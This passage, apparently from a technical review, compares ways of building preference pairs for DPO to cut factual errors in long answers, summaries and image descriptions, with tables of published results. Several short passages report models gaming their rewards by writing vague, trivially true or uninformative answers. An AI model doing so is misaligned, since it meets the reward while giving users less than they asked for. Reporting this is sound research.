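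Vague claims can still win under this rule. "Elena Marsh was born in England" is a safer claim about the invented botanist than "Elena Marsh was born in Leeds", but it is less informative. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saw a model trained with VeriScore as its reward move towards general, trivially true statements.

**Changing the loss** keeps all the pairs. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, the words and word pieces that a model writes, so longer responses can have log-ratios further from zero. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1. The log-ratio becomes −16 for a chosen response of 160 tokens and −40 for a rejected response of 400. The gap grows to 24, which lowers the loss even though every token's log-probability fell by the same amount.

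*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduced SamPO, which counts the same number of randomly drawn tokens from each response. In the example, it would compare −16 with −16, leaving no gap. The paper also tested a set of general preference pairs in which the chosen response was always shorter, as it often is after ranking by precision. Standard DPO collapsed on this set, while SamPO scored 9.2% higher, a normal level.

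However, a corrected loss does not guarantee longer answers. When Yamamoto and Kawahara trained with SamPO, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose, but the outputs shrank to "Answer:" and a letter.

Another option is to add a margin to the loss that accounts for the length difference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(\ell_l-\ell_w)\big),\qquad\alpha>0.$$

The added term is positive when the chosen response is shorter, which gives the pair less weight in training, while pairs with a longer chosen response get more weight. But if the chosen response is shorter in every pair, the term weakens the push towards brevity but cannot reverse it.

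**Tie training** adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in an irrelevant feature, and picks the winner of each pair at random. Moya and colleagues show how to choose the most useful ties, such as those whose two responses get the most unequal rewards from a DPO-trained model. Tie training suits wordiness, since the same facts can fill 100 words or 200, but not the number of claims, since an answer with additional true facts is usually better.

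The clearest test of these corrections would rank the same samples with and without length control and train a model on each set. The closest experiment comes from ACPO, which ranks samples by consistency instead of fact-checking. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses with others chosen for their length. Favouring short or long responses lowered precision, and balancing the lengths increased the number of claims.

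### When is it right to leave something out?

A model that has not learned where Marsh studied should not name a university. Omitting this detail is a fault when the model has learned it, or when the reader cannot tell that something important is missing.

The right amount of detail depends on how much harm errors do. If a false claim does $c$ times as much harm as a true claim does good, an answer with $S$ supported and $U$ unsupported claims is worth $S-cU$, and adding a claim helps if its probability of being true exceeds $c/(1+c)$. Response A is worth $14-6c$ and response B is worth $7-c$, so A is better if $c$ is below 1.4. A reader looking for ideas might prefer A, while a doctor checking a drug dose would probably prefer B.

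The same calculation shows whether the tuned models lost too much. The last column gives the value of $c$ above which a model's answers are better after tuning than before.

| Training, tested on biographies | Correct claims lost | Incorrect claims removed | Better if $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune-MC, Llama-1 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.35 |
| FactTune-MC, Llama-2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| FLAME, factuality pairs only | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
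| Mask-DPO | 4.7 | 16.3 | 0.29 |

All four tuned models lost some correct claims but removed more errors. Even a reader who minds an error only half as much as they value a correct claim would prefer them. This assumes all claims matter equally, which is rarely true. Leaving out a person's profession, for example, is worse than leaving out the name of their school. *Beyond Precision* therefore gives more important facts more weight when measuring recall.

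Chen, Asai and colleagues show how selectively a model can omit claims. They used online reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contradicted nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. This reward seems to strongly favour short answers. If each claim independently has a 70% chance of being right, an answer with 8 claims has no errors 5.8% of the time, and one with 20 claims has none 0.08% of the time.

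Yet the trained Qwen3-8B model mostly dropped false claims. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Its answers to general instructions also became shorter, but judges preferred them about as often as before. DPO training on pairs whose lengths differed by less than 10% reduced the error rate on biographies only from 76.2% to 66.9%, compared with 45.8% for the online model.

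The penalty for moving away from the reference model was essential. When it was too weak, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers. Since answering "I don't know" also earns the full reward, only the penalty trains the model to keep including facts it can state correctly.

FLAME's examples suggest similar selectivity. The model trained on both helpfulness and factuality pairs wrote a detailed biography of the well-known actor Ji Sung, but a fairly short one of the less famous Marianne McAndrew. The model trained only for helpfulness wrote about McAndrew at length and made many errors.

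Users could also choose how cautious an answer should be. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow requests for a given level of confidence. They had the model estimate how likely each claim in its biographies was to be true, then deleted the least certain claims until the rest reached the target precision. GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into text, keeping the original wording where possible. The researchers then trained the model on the edited biographies with supervised fine-tuning.

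Before training, none of its biographies was entirely correct, even when the prompt asked for complete confidence. After training, 23.6% were. With a target of 90%, the share of biographies that met it rose from 3.8% to 12.6%. The model learned to omit some doubtful details, but it still usually missed the target.

### What injected errors do not teach about omission

Injecting errors can avoid the length problem almost completely because the two responses can be matched in length and content, but KnowTuning's rewritten pairs do not avoid it.

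But if the two responses differ only in which university they name, the pair cannot teach the model to leave the university out. A model that has never learned where Marsh studied is trained only to favor one name over another. Some injection methods even discourage omission. KnowTuning's deletion pairs always mark the fuller answer as preferred, even if the model never learned the deleted facts, and F-DPO gives vague or incomplete answers the same label as false ones. TrueBrief comes closer to teaching omission because some of its rejected summaries add details that the chosen summary lacks.

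A builder could teach both by first asking the model what it knows. Suppose it reliably knows Marsh's birthplace but not her university:

| Detail | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Known | "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Leeds." | "Elena Marsh was a botanist." |
| Unknown | "Elena Marsh was a botanist." | "Elena Marsh was a botanist who studied at Durham." |

With equal numbers of both, the chosen response would be longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest, so length alone would not predict which response was chosen. To rank the pairs correctly for new people, the model would have to use its own knowledge of each detail.

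## Which source of pairs lowers error rates more in text?

No published experiment on open-ended long answers seems to change only the source of the rejected response. Such an experiment would use the same prompts and chosen responses in two runs, with the model's own responses that failed fact-checking as the rejected responses in one run and falsified copies of the chosen responses in the other. FLAME's pilot study and EVER changed the chosen text instead. The closest evidence on long answers is Lyu and colleagues' comparison of KnowTuning with FactTune. KnowTuning had a slightly lower error rate, but the methods differ in much more than their rejected responses. Experiments on summaries isolate the effect of the rejected text better, and neither source has a consistent advantage in them.

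### KnowTuning against FactTune

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B and 13B on general and medical questions. They used GPT-3.5 to check each claim in the trained models' answers against the dataset's reference answer. The cells show correct and incorrect claims per answer, with the error rate in brackets.

| Model and questions | SFT | FactTune | KnowTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general | 7.77 / 1.85 (19.2%) | 11.25 / 1.92 (14.6%) | 14.40 / 2.36 (14.1%) |
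| 13B, general | 9.96 / 2.21 (18.2%) | 12.73 / 2.12 (14.3%) | 15.44 / 2.20 (12.5%) |
| 7B, medical | 16.11 / 1.73 (9.7%) | 12.83 / 0.83 (6.1%) | 18.04 / 0.98 (5.2%) |
| 13B, medical | 16.82 / 1.66 (9.0%) | 13.02 / 1.01 (7.2%) | 19.01 / 1.11 (5.5%) |

KnowTuning had a lower error rate than FactTune in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, although its answers contained more errors each time. Its rate was lower because its answers also contained more correct claims. With the 7B model, for example, its medical answers averaged 5.2 more correct claims and 0.15 more errors than FactTune's. Most readers would accept the extra errors in exchange for the extra correct claims. The exchange is least favourable for the 7B model's general answers, but even there FactTune's answers are better only if an error does over seven times as much harm as a correct claim does good.

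However, the grading may favour KnowTuning. A true claim missing from the reference answer can count as an error, and KnowTuning's chosen responses are reworded reference answers. A model trained on them may learn to cover what references usually cover, which would raise its score without making its answers more accurate.

The comparison also included a baseline that ranked answers by overall helpfulness, as scored by a language model. Its error rates were 1.0 to 2.5 points above FactTune's. Ranking by helpfulness instead of facts therefore achieved between a third and three quarters of FactTune's improvement over SFT.

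Human judges found KnowTuning's answers more factual than FactTune's in 28% to 43% of comparisons and less factual in 11% to 17%, and called the rest ties. The difference in completeness was much larger. On medical questions, for example, the judges found the 13B KnowTuning model's answer more complete 78% of the time and FactTune's 15.5% of the time.

### How much of this comes from the injected errors?

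KnowTuning adds a training stage before DPO. Lyu and colleagues select the claims in each reference answer that the fine-tuned model predicts least well, and GPT-3.5 writes a new question and answer about them. The model then trains on these together with the original questions. This training on difficult facts should reduce errors regardless of which preference pairs DPO uses.

The DPO stage differs too. It adds a supervised loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\gamma$:

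$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}.$$

The second term directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which DPO can lower when used alone. Also, only a third of KnowTuning's pairs contain false claims.

The GPT-4 comparisons that showed the effect of removing each kind of pair also covered the additional stage. They used the 7B model and general questions:

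| Part removed | Factuality: reduced model won / lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with false claims | 8.5% / 21.0% | −12.5 |
| Additional training stage | 16.0% / 26.5% | −10.5 |
| All three kinds of pairs | 16.0% / 32.0% | −16.0 |

The additional stage improved factuality almost as much as the false claims did. Lyu and colleagues do not report error rates for the reduced models. They also did not test removing only the supervised loss, or training on FactTune's pairs with the same additional stage and supervised loss. Their results therefore support attributing some of KnowTuning's improvement to the injected errors, but not its lead over FactTune.

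### What summarization research found before DPO

A summary's errors are easier to define than a biography's because the source document contains the evidence. Before DPO existed, researchers compared several ways of producing bad summaries. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) fine-tuned the summarization models BART and PEGASUS on two sets of news articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. XSum has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, while CNN/DailyMail's summaries stay closer to the article's wording.

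The correct summaries were the reference and a version of it translated into German and back. The incorrect ones came from four sources:

- **Entity swap.** Software replaces a name in the reference with another name of the same type from the article.
- **Mask-and-fill.** BART fills in a hidden name, or two hidden phrases that are grammatically related, without seeing the article.
- **Regeneration.** A summarization model reads the article and the start of the reference, then writes its own ending.
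- **Low-confidence outputs.** These are a summarization model's own summaries, kept if it gave a low probability to the first part of a name or number.

The last source needs no fact-checker. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of the incorrect name "Manchester City" and 0.92 to "Wayne" in Wayne Rooney's name, which was correct although the article did not contain it.

Cao and Wang used a contrastive loss, which acts on vectors that represent whole summaries. For two correct summaries $i$ and $j$ of the same article, it is

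$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for summary $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other summaries, correct and incorrect. Training moves the correct summaries' vectors together and away from the others, while an ordinary supervised loss teaches the model to write the reference.

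The next table shows scores on QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether the questions from each text can be answered using the other. The scores for mask-and-fill and regeneration are for the versions that alter related phrases instead of single names.

| Incorrect summaries | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail |
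|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Entity swap | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| Mask-and-fill | 33.35 | 51.03 | 33.06 | 51.17 |
| Regeneration | 33.22 | 50.96 | 33.16 | 51.16 |
| Low-confidence outputs | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Training on the models' own low-confidence outputs gave the best or joint-best score in three of the four settings and the worst in the fourth. No two sources differed by more than about a third of a point. On XSum, human judges compared BART trained on low-confidence outputs with BART after ordinary fine-tuning. They rated the former more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. They did not rate a model trained on edited references with the same loss, so we can't use their ratings to compare the sources.

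The ranking also depends on the loss. Cao and Wang tried unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every word in an incorrect summary. For PEGASUS on XSum, low-confidence outputs were the best source with the contrastive loss but by far the worst with unlikelihood training, where they lowered the score to 31.66, compared with 32.50 for a model trained without incorrect summaries. One possible reason is that a model's own summary contains many correct words in contexts that never occur in the reference, so training on the reference doesn't raise their probability again. DPO also lowers the probability of the whole rejected text, so CLIFF's ranking may not apply to DPO.

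Mixing the sources seemed to help. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 51.05 with either entity swaps or low-confidence outputs alone, but 51.32 with both. The other four mixtures with low-confidence outputs also scored higher than each of their sources alone. The gains are small, and the mixtures may have contained more incorrect summaries per article, which could explain the gains.

### Do likely errors teach more than unlikely ones?

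In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested which properties of the incorrect summaries matter. They used long clinical, chemical and biomedical documents, whose reference summaries average 200 to 400 tokens. They fine-tuned a model called PRIMERA, then trained it further with a contrastive loss similar to CLIFF's, a step called calibration.

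For each document, they made 60 incorrect summaries by mask-and-fill and by swapping scientific terms and numbers. The six correct summaries were the reference and five paraphrases by GPT-3. Each run used two correct and two incorrect summaries per document, and the runs differed only in the rule for choosing them. The table shows the resulting change in faithfulness in standard deviations, averaged over several automatic measures.

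| Rule for choosing summaries | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Likely incorrect, unlikely correct | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Unlikely incorrect, likely correct | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Largest gap in faithfulness | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Smallest gap in faithfulness | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |

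On average, calibration helped most when the fine-tuned model gave the incorrect summaries a high probability and the correct ones a low probability. The advantage over choosing pairs by the opposite rule was large for chemical papers, moderate for biomedical papers and absent for clinical notes. In the chemical runs, calibration helped less as the probability of the correct summaries rose relative to that of the incorrect ones, with a correlation of −0.91.

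This fits the argument that rejecting York, the model's usual error about the invented botanist Elena Marsh, helps more than rejecting Cardiff. It also suggests that injected errors can provide some of the same benefit if the builder selects ones the model might have made. However, the rule also changed the correct summaries, and Adams and colleagues describe their findings as trends rather than causes.

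Chemists then marked the errors in generated abstracts for 25 papers. They found 3.24 errors per abstract before calibration and 1.90 after training with likely incorrect summaries. They also ranked the more accurate abstracts as slightly less relevant.

The study doesn't show whether the model's own outputs would have worked better. It used them only in separate experiments, which ranked them by similarity to the reference summary and used a different loss. Those runs improved faithfulness by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.133 for the runs with corrupted references. But the runs with the model's own outputs were meant to improve relevance, and none ranked those outputs by faithfulness.

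### Changing only the rejected summary

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, used DPO and came closest to isolating the rejected text. They fine-tuned a model on half of the training data. For the other half, the reference was always the chosen response, and two models wrote the rejected one together. One was the fine-tuned model, which could read the source. The other was the original pre-trained model, which saw only the words written so far. For each token $y_t$, a random draw decided which model to use:

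$$y_t\sim\begin{cases}p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t},c) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha,\\[4pt] p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha.\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the source and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If $\alpha=0$, the rejected response is an ordinary sample from the model being trained. If $\alpha=1$, it does not depend on the source.

Duong and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for Llama-2 7B on ToTTo, a task in which the model describes highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table in a sentence. The results fell into three ranges:

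- **Low $\alpha$.** The chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. The model began to repeat itself, and its faithfulness fell.
- **High $\alpha$.** The model could easily tell the responses apart and learned little. Its scores approached those of ordinary fine-tuning.
- **$\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6.** Faithfulness was highest. At 0.5, the chosen responses kept their probability.

The patterns were similar in summarization. The best $\alpha$ was in the middle range, and with it an automatic faithfulness score on ToTTo rose from 46.4 with supervised fine-tuning to 51.9. On XSum, AlignScore, another automatic faithfulness score, rose from 56.3 to 65.1. People who compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions found SCOPE's more faithful in 40% of them and the fine-tuned model's in 15%.

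Nobody had checked the samples at $\alpha=0$ for errors, so these results don't show that DPO should avoid using the model's own text as the rejected response. Many of the samples were presumably faithful, so DPO would have penalised good text for differing from the reference, as it did in the experiments that led to Style-Debiased DPO. That would also explain why likely errors helped Adams and colleagues, whose incorrect summaries contained deliberate errors. A fair test of sampling would have kept only the samples with errors. Duong and colleagues considered this the ideal method but avoided it because detecting such errors automatically is difficult.

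At $\alpha=0.5$, about half the tokens in the mixed text come from a model without access to the source, and these tokens can appear anywhere. The mixed text is therefore neither a typical injected-error response, which is a falsified copy of the reference, nor the model's natural output.

Duong and colleagues also applied CLIFF's mask-and-fill method to Llama-2 7B. AlignScore rose only from 56.3 to 57.5 on XSum and fell from 46.9 to 45.6 on summaries of medical papers, where SCOPE reached 58.2. SCOPE used a different loss as well as different rejected responses, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the responses.

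### Injected errors against corrected ones

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared injected-error pairs with corrected pairs for summaries of clinical notes. For the injected-error pairs, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 added errors to the reference summary, and the original was the chosen response. For the corrected pairs, the same models tried to improve summaries written by GPT-2, a small model, and the edited version was the chosen response.

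They trained GPT-2 with DPO on each set. The table includes an F1 score for medical terms shared with the reference, a factuality score from GPT-4, and the verdict of two medical students who compared 50 summaries with those of the SFT model.

| Training | Medical terms | GPT-4's score | Wins against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.8 | 3.96 | – |
| Errors injected by GPT-4 | 34.8 | 4.42 | 78% |
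| Errors corrected by GPT-4 | 33.6 | 4.34 | 72% |
| Errors injected by GPT-3.5 | 32.8 | 4.24 | 62% |
| Errors corrected by GPT-3.5 | 32.9 | 4.44 | 66% |

Injection did slightly better than correction on all three measures when GPT-4 was the editor, and slightly worse on all three when GPT-3.5 was. The difference between 78% and 72% is three summaries out of 50. The choice of editor affected the students' verdicts more than the choice between injecting and correcting.

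The pairs had problems. A doctor and two medical students examined ten examples. They preferred the falsified summary to the reference only 7% of the time, so the injected pairs were mostly in the right order. But they preferred GPT-4's corrected summary to GPT-2's original only 27% of the time, which suggests that many corrected pairs were in the wrong order. Many of the injected errors were omissions, because the editing prompt asked for deletions as well as additions. The examiners judged that 72% of GPT-4's deletions caused a hallucination, but only 35% of its additions did.

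Llama-2 7B improved when trained on pairs with injected errors. The score GPT-4 gave it rose from 6.48 to 6.71, and its score for medical terms rose from 35.5 to 36.8. When trained on corrected pairs, it did much worse than its SFT version. However, those pairs contained GPT-2's errors, not Llama-2's own, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to such weak summaries were too simple to help the larger model. The result is a reason to avoid reusing another model's mistakes, but it is little evidence about correcting a model's own.

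### Closely matched pairs without injection

One advantage of injecting errors is that the two responses can be nearly identical. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, got closely matched pairs from the model's own outputs. They paired the top two summaries from beam search, which generates text by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. They kept a pair only if two automatic factuality measures both scored the same summary higher, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs.

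For BART on XSum, they also paired the best beam-search summary with a greedy one, made by always taking the most probable next token, and with one sampled at random. AlignScore was 61.9 before DPO.

| Paired with the best beam-search summary | Similarity | AlignScore, order checked | AlignScore, beam-search summary always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best beam-search summary | 94.0 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
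| Greedy summary | 82.6 | 86.1 | 36.3 |
| Random sample | 34.9 | 72.0 | 66.4 |

Checking helped a lot when the two summaries in a pair were similar. Always choosing the best beam-search summary gives the right order on average, but it is often wrong when the two summaries are almost equally good. With greedy summaries, unchecked pairs made the model much worse, while checked pairs raised its score by 24 points.

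Random samples scored 19.2 for faithfulness and beam-search summaries scored 61.9, yet pairs containing random samples helped least. This is some evidence against always pairing the best sample with the worst, which is what FLAME and Mask-DPO do. But these summaries were only about 23 words long, so the result may not hold for longer text. Two nearly identical biographies would probably share most of their errors, leaving less for DPO to correct.

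Unlike Ye and colleagues, Lakara and colleagues tested injected errors. Their results support a similar conclusion about closeness, since light paraphrasing worked better than heavy paraphrasing. Both studies also found smaller benefits in stronger models. Ye and colleagues' pairs raised AlignScore on XSum by 2.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both models started above 80, so they had less room to improve than BART.

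GPT-4o-mini judged the more faithful summaries better overall than the SFT model's in only 39% to 51% of comparisons across the models and datasets. It tended to favour summaries with more detail, and the tuned models had left some details out.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the studies that compared different sources or kinds of pairs. It omits F-DPO because Chaduvula and colleagues did not test its injected errors separately. Only KnowTuning's comparison with FactTune reports an error rate for long answers. The summarization studies mostly use automatic faithfulness scores.

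| Study | Task | Chosen text | Rejected text | What else differed | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Long answers | Reworded references (KnowTuning) or better candidate answers (FactTune) | False, incomplete or shuffled claims, or worse candidate answers | Additional training stage, supervised loss, other kinds of pairs | KnowTuning's error rate 0.5 to 1.8 points lower, but more errors per answer |
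| Cao and Wang | News summaries | References and back-translations | Edited references or low-confidence outputs | Contrastive loss, possibly the number of incorrect summaries | Scores within about 0.3 points, no consistent winner |
| Adams and colleagues | Scientific summaries | References and paraphrases | Corrupted references, likely or unlikely | Contrastive loss, probability of the correct summaries | Faithfulness up 0.18 standard deviations with likely errors, 0.08 with unlikely ones |
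| Duong and colleagues | Summaries and table descriptions | References | Unchecked samples with varying amounts of ungrounded text | Nothing when only $\alpha$ varied | Best with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6, worse with unaltered samples |
| Mishra and colleagues | Clinical summaries | References or corrected GPT-2 summaries | Falsified references or original GPT-2 summaries | Quality of the chosen text, reliability of the order | Similar for GPT-2, injection better for Llama-2 |
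| Ye and colleagues | One-sentence summaries | Model's own, higher-scoring | Model's own, lower-scoring | Similarity and size of the faithfulness gap | BART's score up 24 to 25 points with similar pairs, 10 with dissimilar ones |
| Lakara and colleagues | Summaries | References | References with different amounts of injected error | Amount of rewording | Faithfulness 0.77 with light paraphrasing, 0.71 with heavy |

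## What do vision-language models show about injected and sampled errors?

Researchers have compared the sources of preference pairs most directly in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When such a model describes a photograph, an error is anything it mentions that the photograph does not show, such as a fork on a table with only a plate and a knife. The evidence is in the image, so a checker does not have to search for it.

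These studies repeatedly use two sets of test images, AMBER and Object HalBench. AMBER has 1,004 images with detailed lists of the objects in them, and Yang and colleagues ran Object HalBench with 300 test cases. Both measure the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. This is stricter than the error rate for biographies, because a single absent object counts against the whole description. AMBER also measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent, which is closer to the biography error rate. Its third measure, coverage, is the share of listed objects that the description mentions, and low coverage can show that a model avoids errors by writing less.

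### How the pairs are built

Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods by whether they inject errors, correct a model's output or rank the model's own samples.

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents POVID, a method that injects errors. The chosen responses are 17,000 answers from the fine-tuning data for LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, falsifies these answers by adding objects that often appear with those in the image, changing how objects relate to each other, or changing attributes such as colour. In one example, two men are in a small boat and one is watching television. The falsified description gives them fishing poles and has both watching.

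A second training stage adds errors from the model itself. The model receives the image with added noise and predicts the most probable word at each position in the chosen response. For example, after "there are a knife and", the noise can make "fork" more probable than the correct word, "plate".

HALVA also injects errors. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) altered selected facts in correct responses, but trained on the pairs with a new loss instead of DPO.

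Correction starts with a response that a model wrote. In *RLHF-V* (2023), human annotators corrected the errors in these responses segment by segment. HA-DPO, from *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), instead uses an OpenAI language model to make the corrections, based on existing annotations of the image. The corrected text is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. HA-DPO also uses pairs with a consistent style and adds a standard language-modelling loss to DPO to keep training stable.

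Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, ranked the model's own samples with a procedure much like FactTune-FS:

1. **Sampling.** The model answers the same prompt about the same image several times, with only the random seed changing.
2. **Splitting.** A language model extracts the atomic claims and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. **Checking.** Another vision-language model looks at the image and answers. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as an error.
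4. **Pairing.** The response with fewer errors becomes the chosen one.

They kept at most two pairs per prompt and dropped pairs with very short chosen responses, so that the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses differed by less than one word. They ran four rounds of DPO, each on pairs from 4,000 new prompts, and used the model from each round to generate the samples for the next.

This method ranks responses by the number of errors, whereas FactTune-FS ranks them by the share of claims that are wrong. Yu and colleagues tested both rules. Human judges agreed with 96.7% of the pairs ranked by number and 83.3% of those ranked by share. After training on pairs ranked by number, 13.3% of descriptions on Object HalBench contained an error, compared with 27.1% after training on pairs ranked by share.

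### Error rates on the same base model

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They retested all the models in this table except HALVA, whose figures come from its own paper.

| Method | Source of pairs | Examples | AMBER: descriptions with an error | AMBER: absent objects | AMBER: coverage | Object HalBench: descriptions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | – | – | 34.7% | 7.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
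| POVID | Injected errors | 17,000 | 34.3% | 7.4% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| HALVA | Injected errors | 21,500 | 32.2% | 6.6% | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| HA-DPO | Corrected output | 6,000 | 35.6% | 7.8% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| RLAIF-V | Ranked samples | 16,000 | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.4% | 16.0% |

RLAIF-V more than halved the share of AMBER descriptions with an error, while the other methods hardly changed it. RLAIF-V's coverage fell by only 1.2 points, so shorter descriptions explain little of the difference. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, since HALVA used more examples.

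Yang and colleagues attribute RLAIF-V's lead to its on-policy pairs, but the methods also used different prompts and losses. In addition, RLAIF-V renewed its pairs after each round, whereas POVID and HA-DPO used fixed sets of chosen responses.

Label quality also mattered a great deal, since training on the model's own samples barely reduced errors when they were ranked poorly. When Yu and colleagues had the checking model give each response one overall score instead of checking its claims, human agreement with the pairs fell from 96.7% to 66.7%. After training on these pairs, the model made errors in 53.1% of Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 20.6% after training on pairs from claim-by-claim checking and 54.5% before training.

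Results for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B also weaken the case that ranked samples are always best. HSA-DPO, another correction method, trains a detector on errors found by GPT-4 and GPT-4V and uses a 34-billion-parameter model to rewrite the faulty sentences. With 8,000 examples, the share of AMBER descriptions that contained an error fell from 31.8% to 13.4%. This result comes from the method's own paper, but it suggests corrected pairs can work about as well as ranked samples.

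The measurements are uncertain. On Object HalBench, Yang and colleagues found an error in 54.0% of descriptions from the model trained with HA-DPO, while Yu and colleagues found one in 39.9%, although their figures for the untrained model were within about a point of each other.

### Comparing rejected responses within one method

Zhou and colleagues tested POVID's two sources of errors separately. They used CHAIR, an older measure that also counts descriptions mentioning absent objects:

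| Rejected responses | Descriptions with an error |
|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 66.8% |
| Errors written by GPT-4V | 39.6% |
| The model's errors on noisy images | 50.4% |
| Both | 31.8% |

Training with rejected responses that contained errors written by GPT-4V reduced hallucinations more than training with errors the model itself made on noisy images. This is evidence that injected errors can help, but the model's own errors were not ordinary samples, because it chose each word of the rejected response after reading the correct text up to that point instead of its own earlier words.

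*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's own errors with ones GPT-4o wrote using HALVA's strategy and kept the rest of the method the same. The model's own errors worked better for both objects and actions. However, the method uses a contrastive loss, and CLIFF's summarization experiments showed that the best source of errors can change with the loss.

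### When only the chosen text changes

Yu and colleagues also varied the chosen responses. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of pairs that used the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. The last column shows accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Object HalBench: descriptions with an error | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | Other models' output | 28.5% | 76.4% |
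| Corrected by people | LLaVA's own samples | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA's own samples | LLaVA's own samples | 10.1% | 80.1% |

When the chosen responses were human-corrected, using LLaVA's own samples as the rejected responses lowered the share of descriptions with an error by only 2.8 points, and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell. Replacing the human-corrected responses with LLaVA's own then lowered that share by another 15.6 points, although the human-corrected responses were more accurate. Yu and colleagues suspect that human text adds superficial patterns that DPO learns instead of accuracy. Similarly, in FLAME's pilot study, preferring more accurate outside text made biographies worse.

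The table may understate the value of rejecting the model's own errors. A human correction stays close to the text it corrects, but the middle row pairs it with a sample that LLaVA wrote separately, so the two also differ in style and content. A fairer test would have people correct LLaVA's own samples.

RLHF-V's pairs do not provide that test, because none of its rejected responses came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. About 39% came from Muffin and 29% from the older LLaVA 1.0. Yu and colleagues compared how well the models avoided errors across eight categories of questions. Muffin's and LLaVA 1.0's scores each correlated at about −0.1 with LLaVA-1.5's. Even so, training on RLHF-V's pairs cut LLaVA-1.5's error rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 28.5%.

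### OPA-DPO: correcting first, then making the corrections probable

On-Policy Alignment DPO, or OPA-DPO, is Yang and colleagues' attempt to combine accurate corrections with on-policy text. They argue that DPO cannot learn a correction that the model would hardly ever write, so they make the corrections more probable before DPO begins:

1. **Write.** The model answers prompts about images.
2. **Correct.** GPT-4V sees the image, the answer and a reference answer. It scores each sentence for errors and changes the faulty ones as little as possible.
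3. **Align.** SFT trains the model on the corrected and reference answers for two passes.
4. **Compare.** DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference model. It prefers both the corrected and the reference answer to the original.

The final loss has two additional parts. Let $y_c$ be a corrected or reference answer and $y_g$ the model's original answer. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio for the real image and $\rho'$ the log-ratio when 30% of the pixels are hidden. Leaving aside the weights that emphasise the sentences GPT-4V marked, the loss for each pair is

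$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}={}&-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_c)-\rho(y_g)]\big)\\&-0.2\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_c)-\rho'(y_c)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_c)\big).\end{aligned}$$

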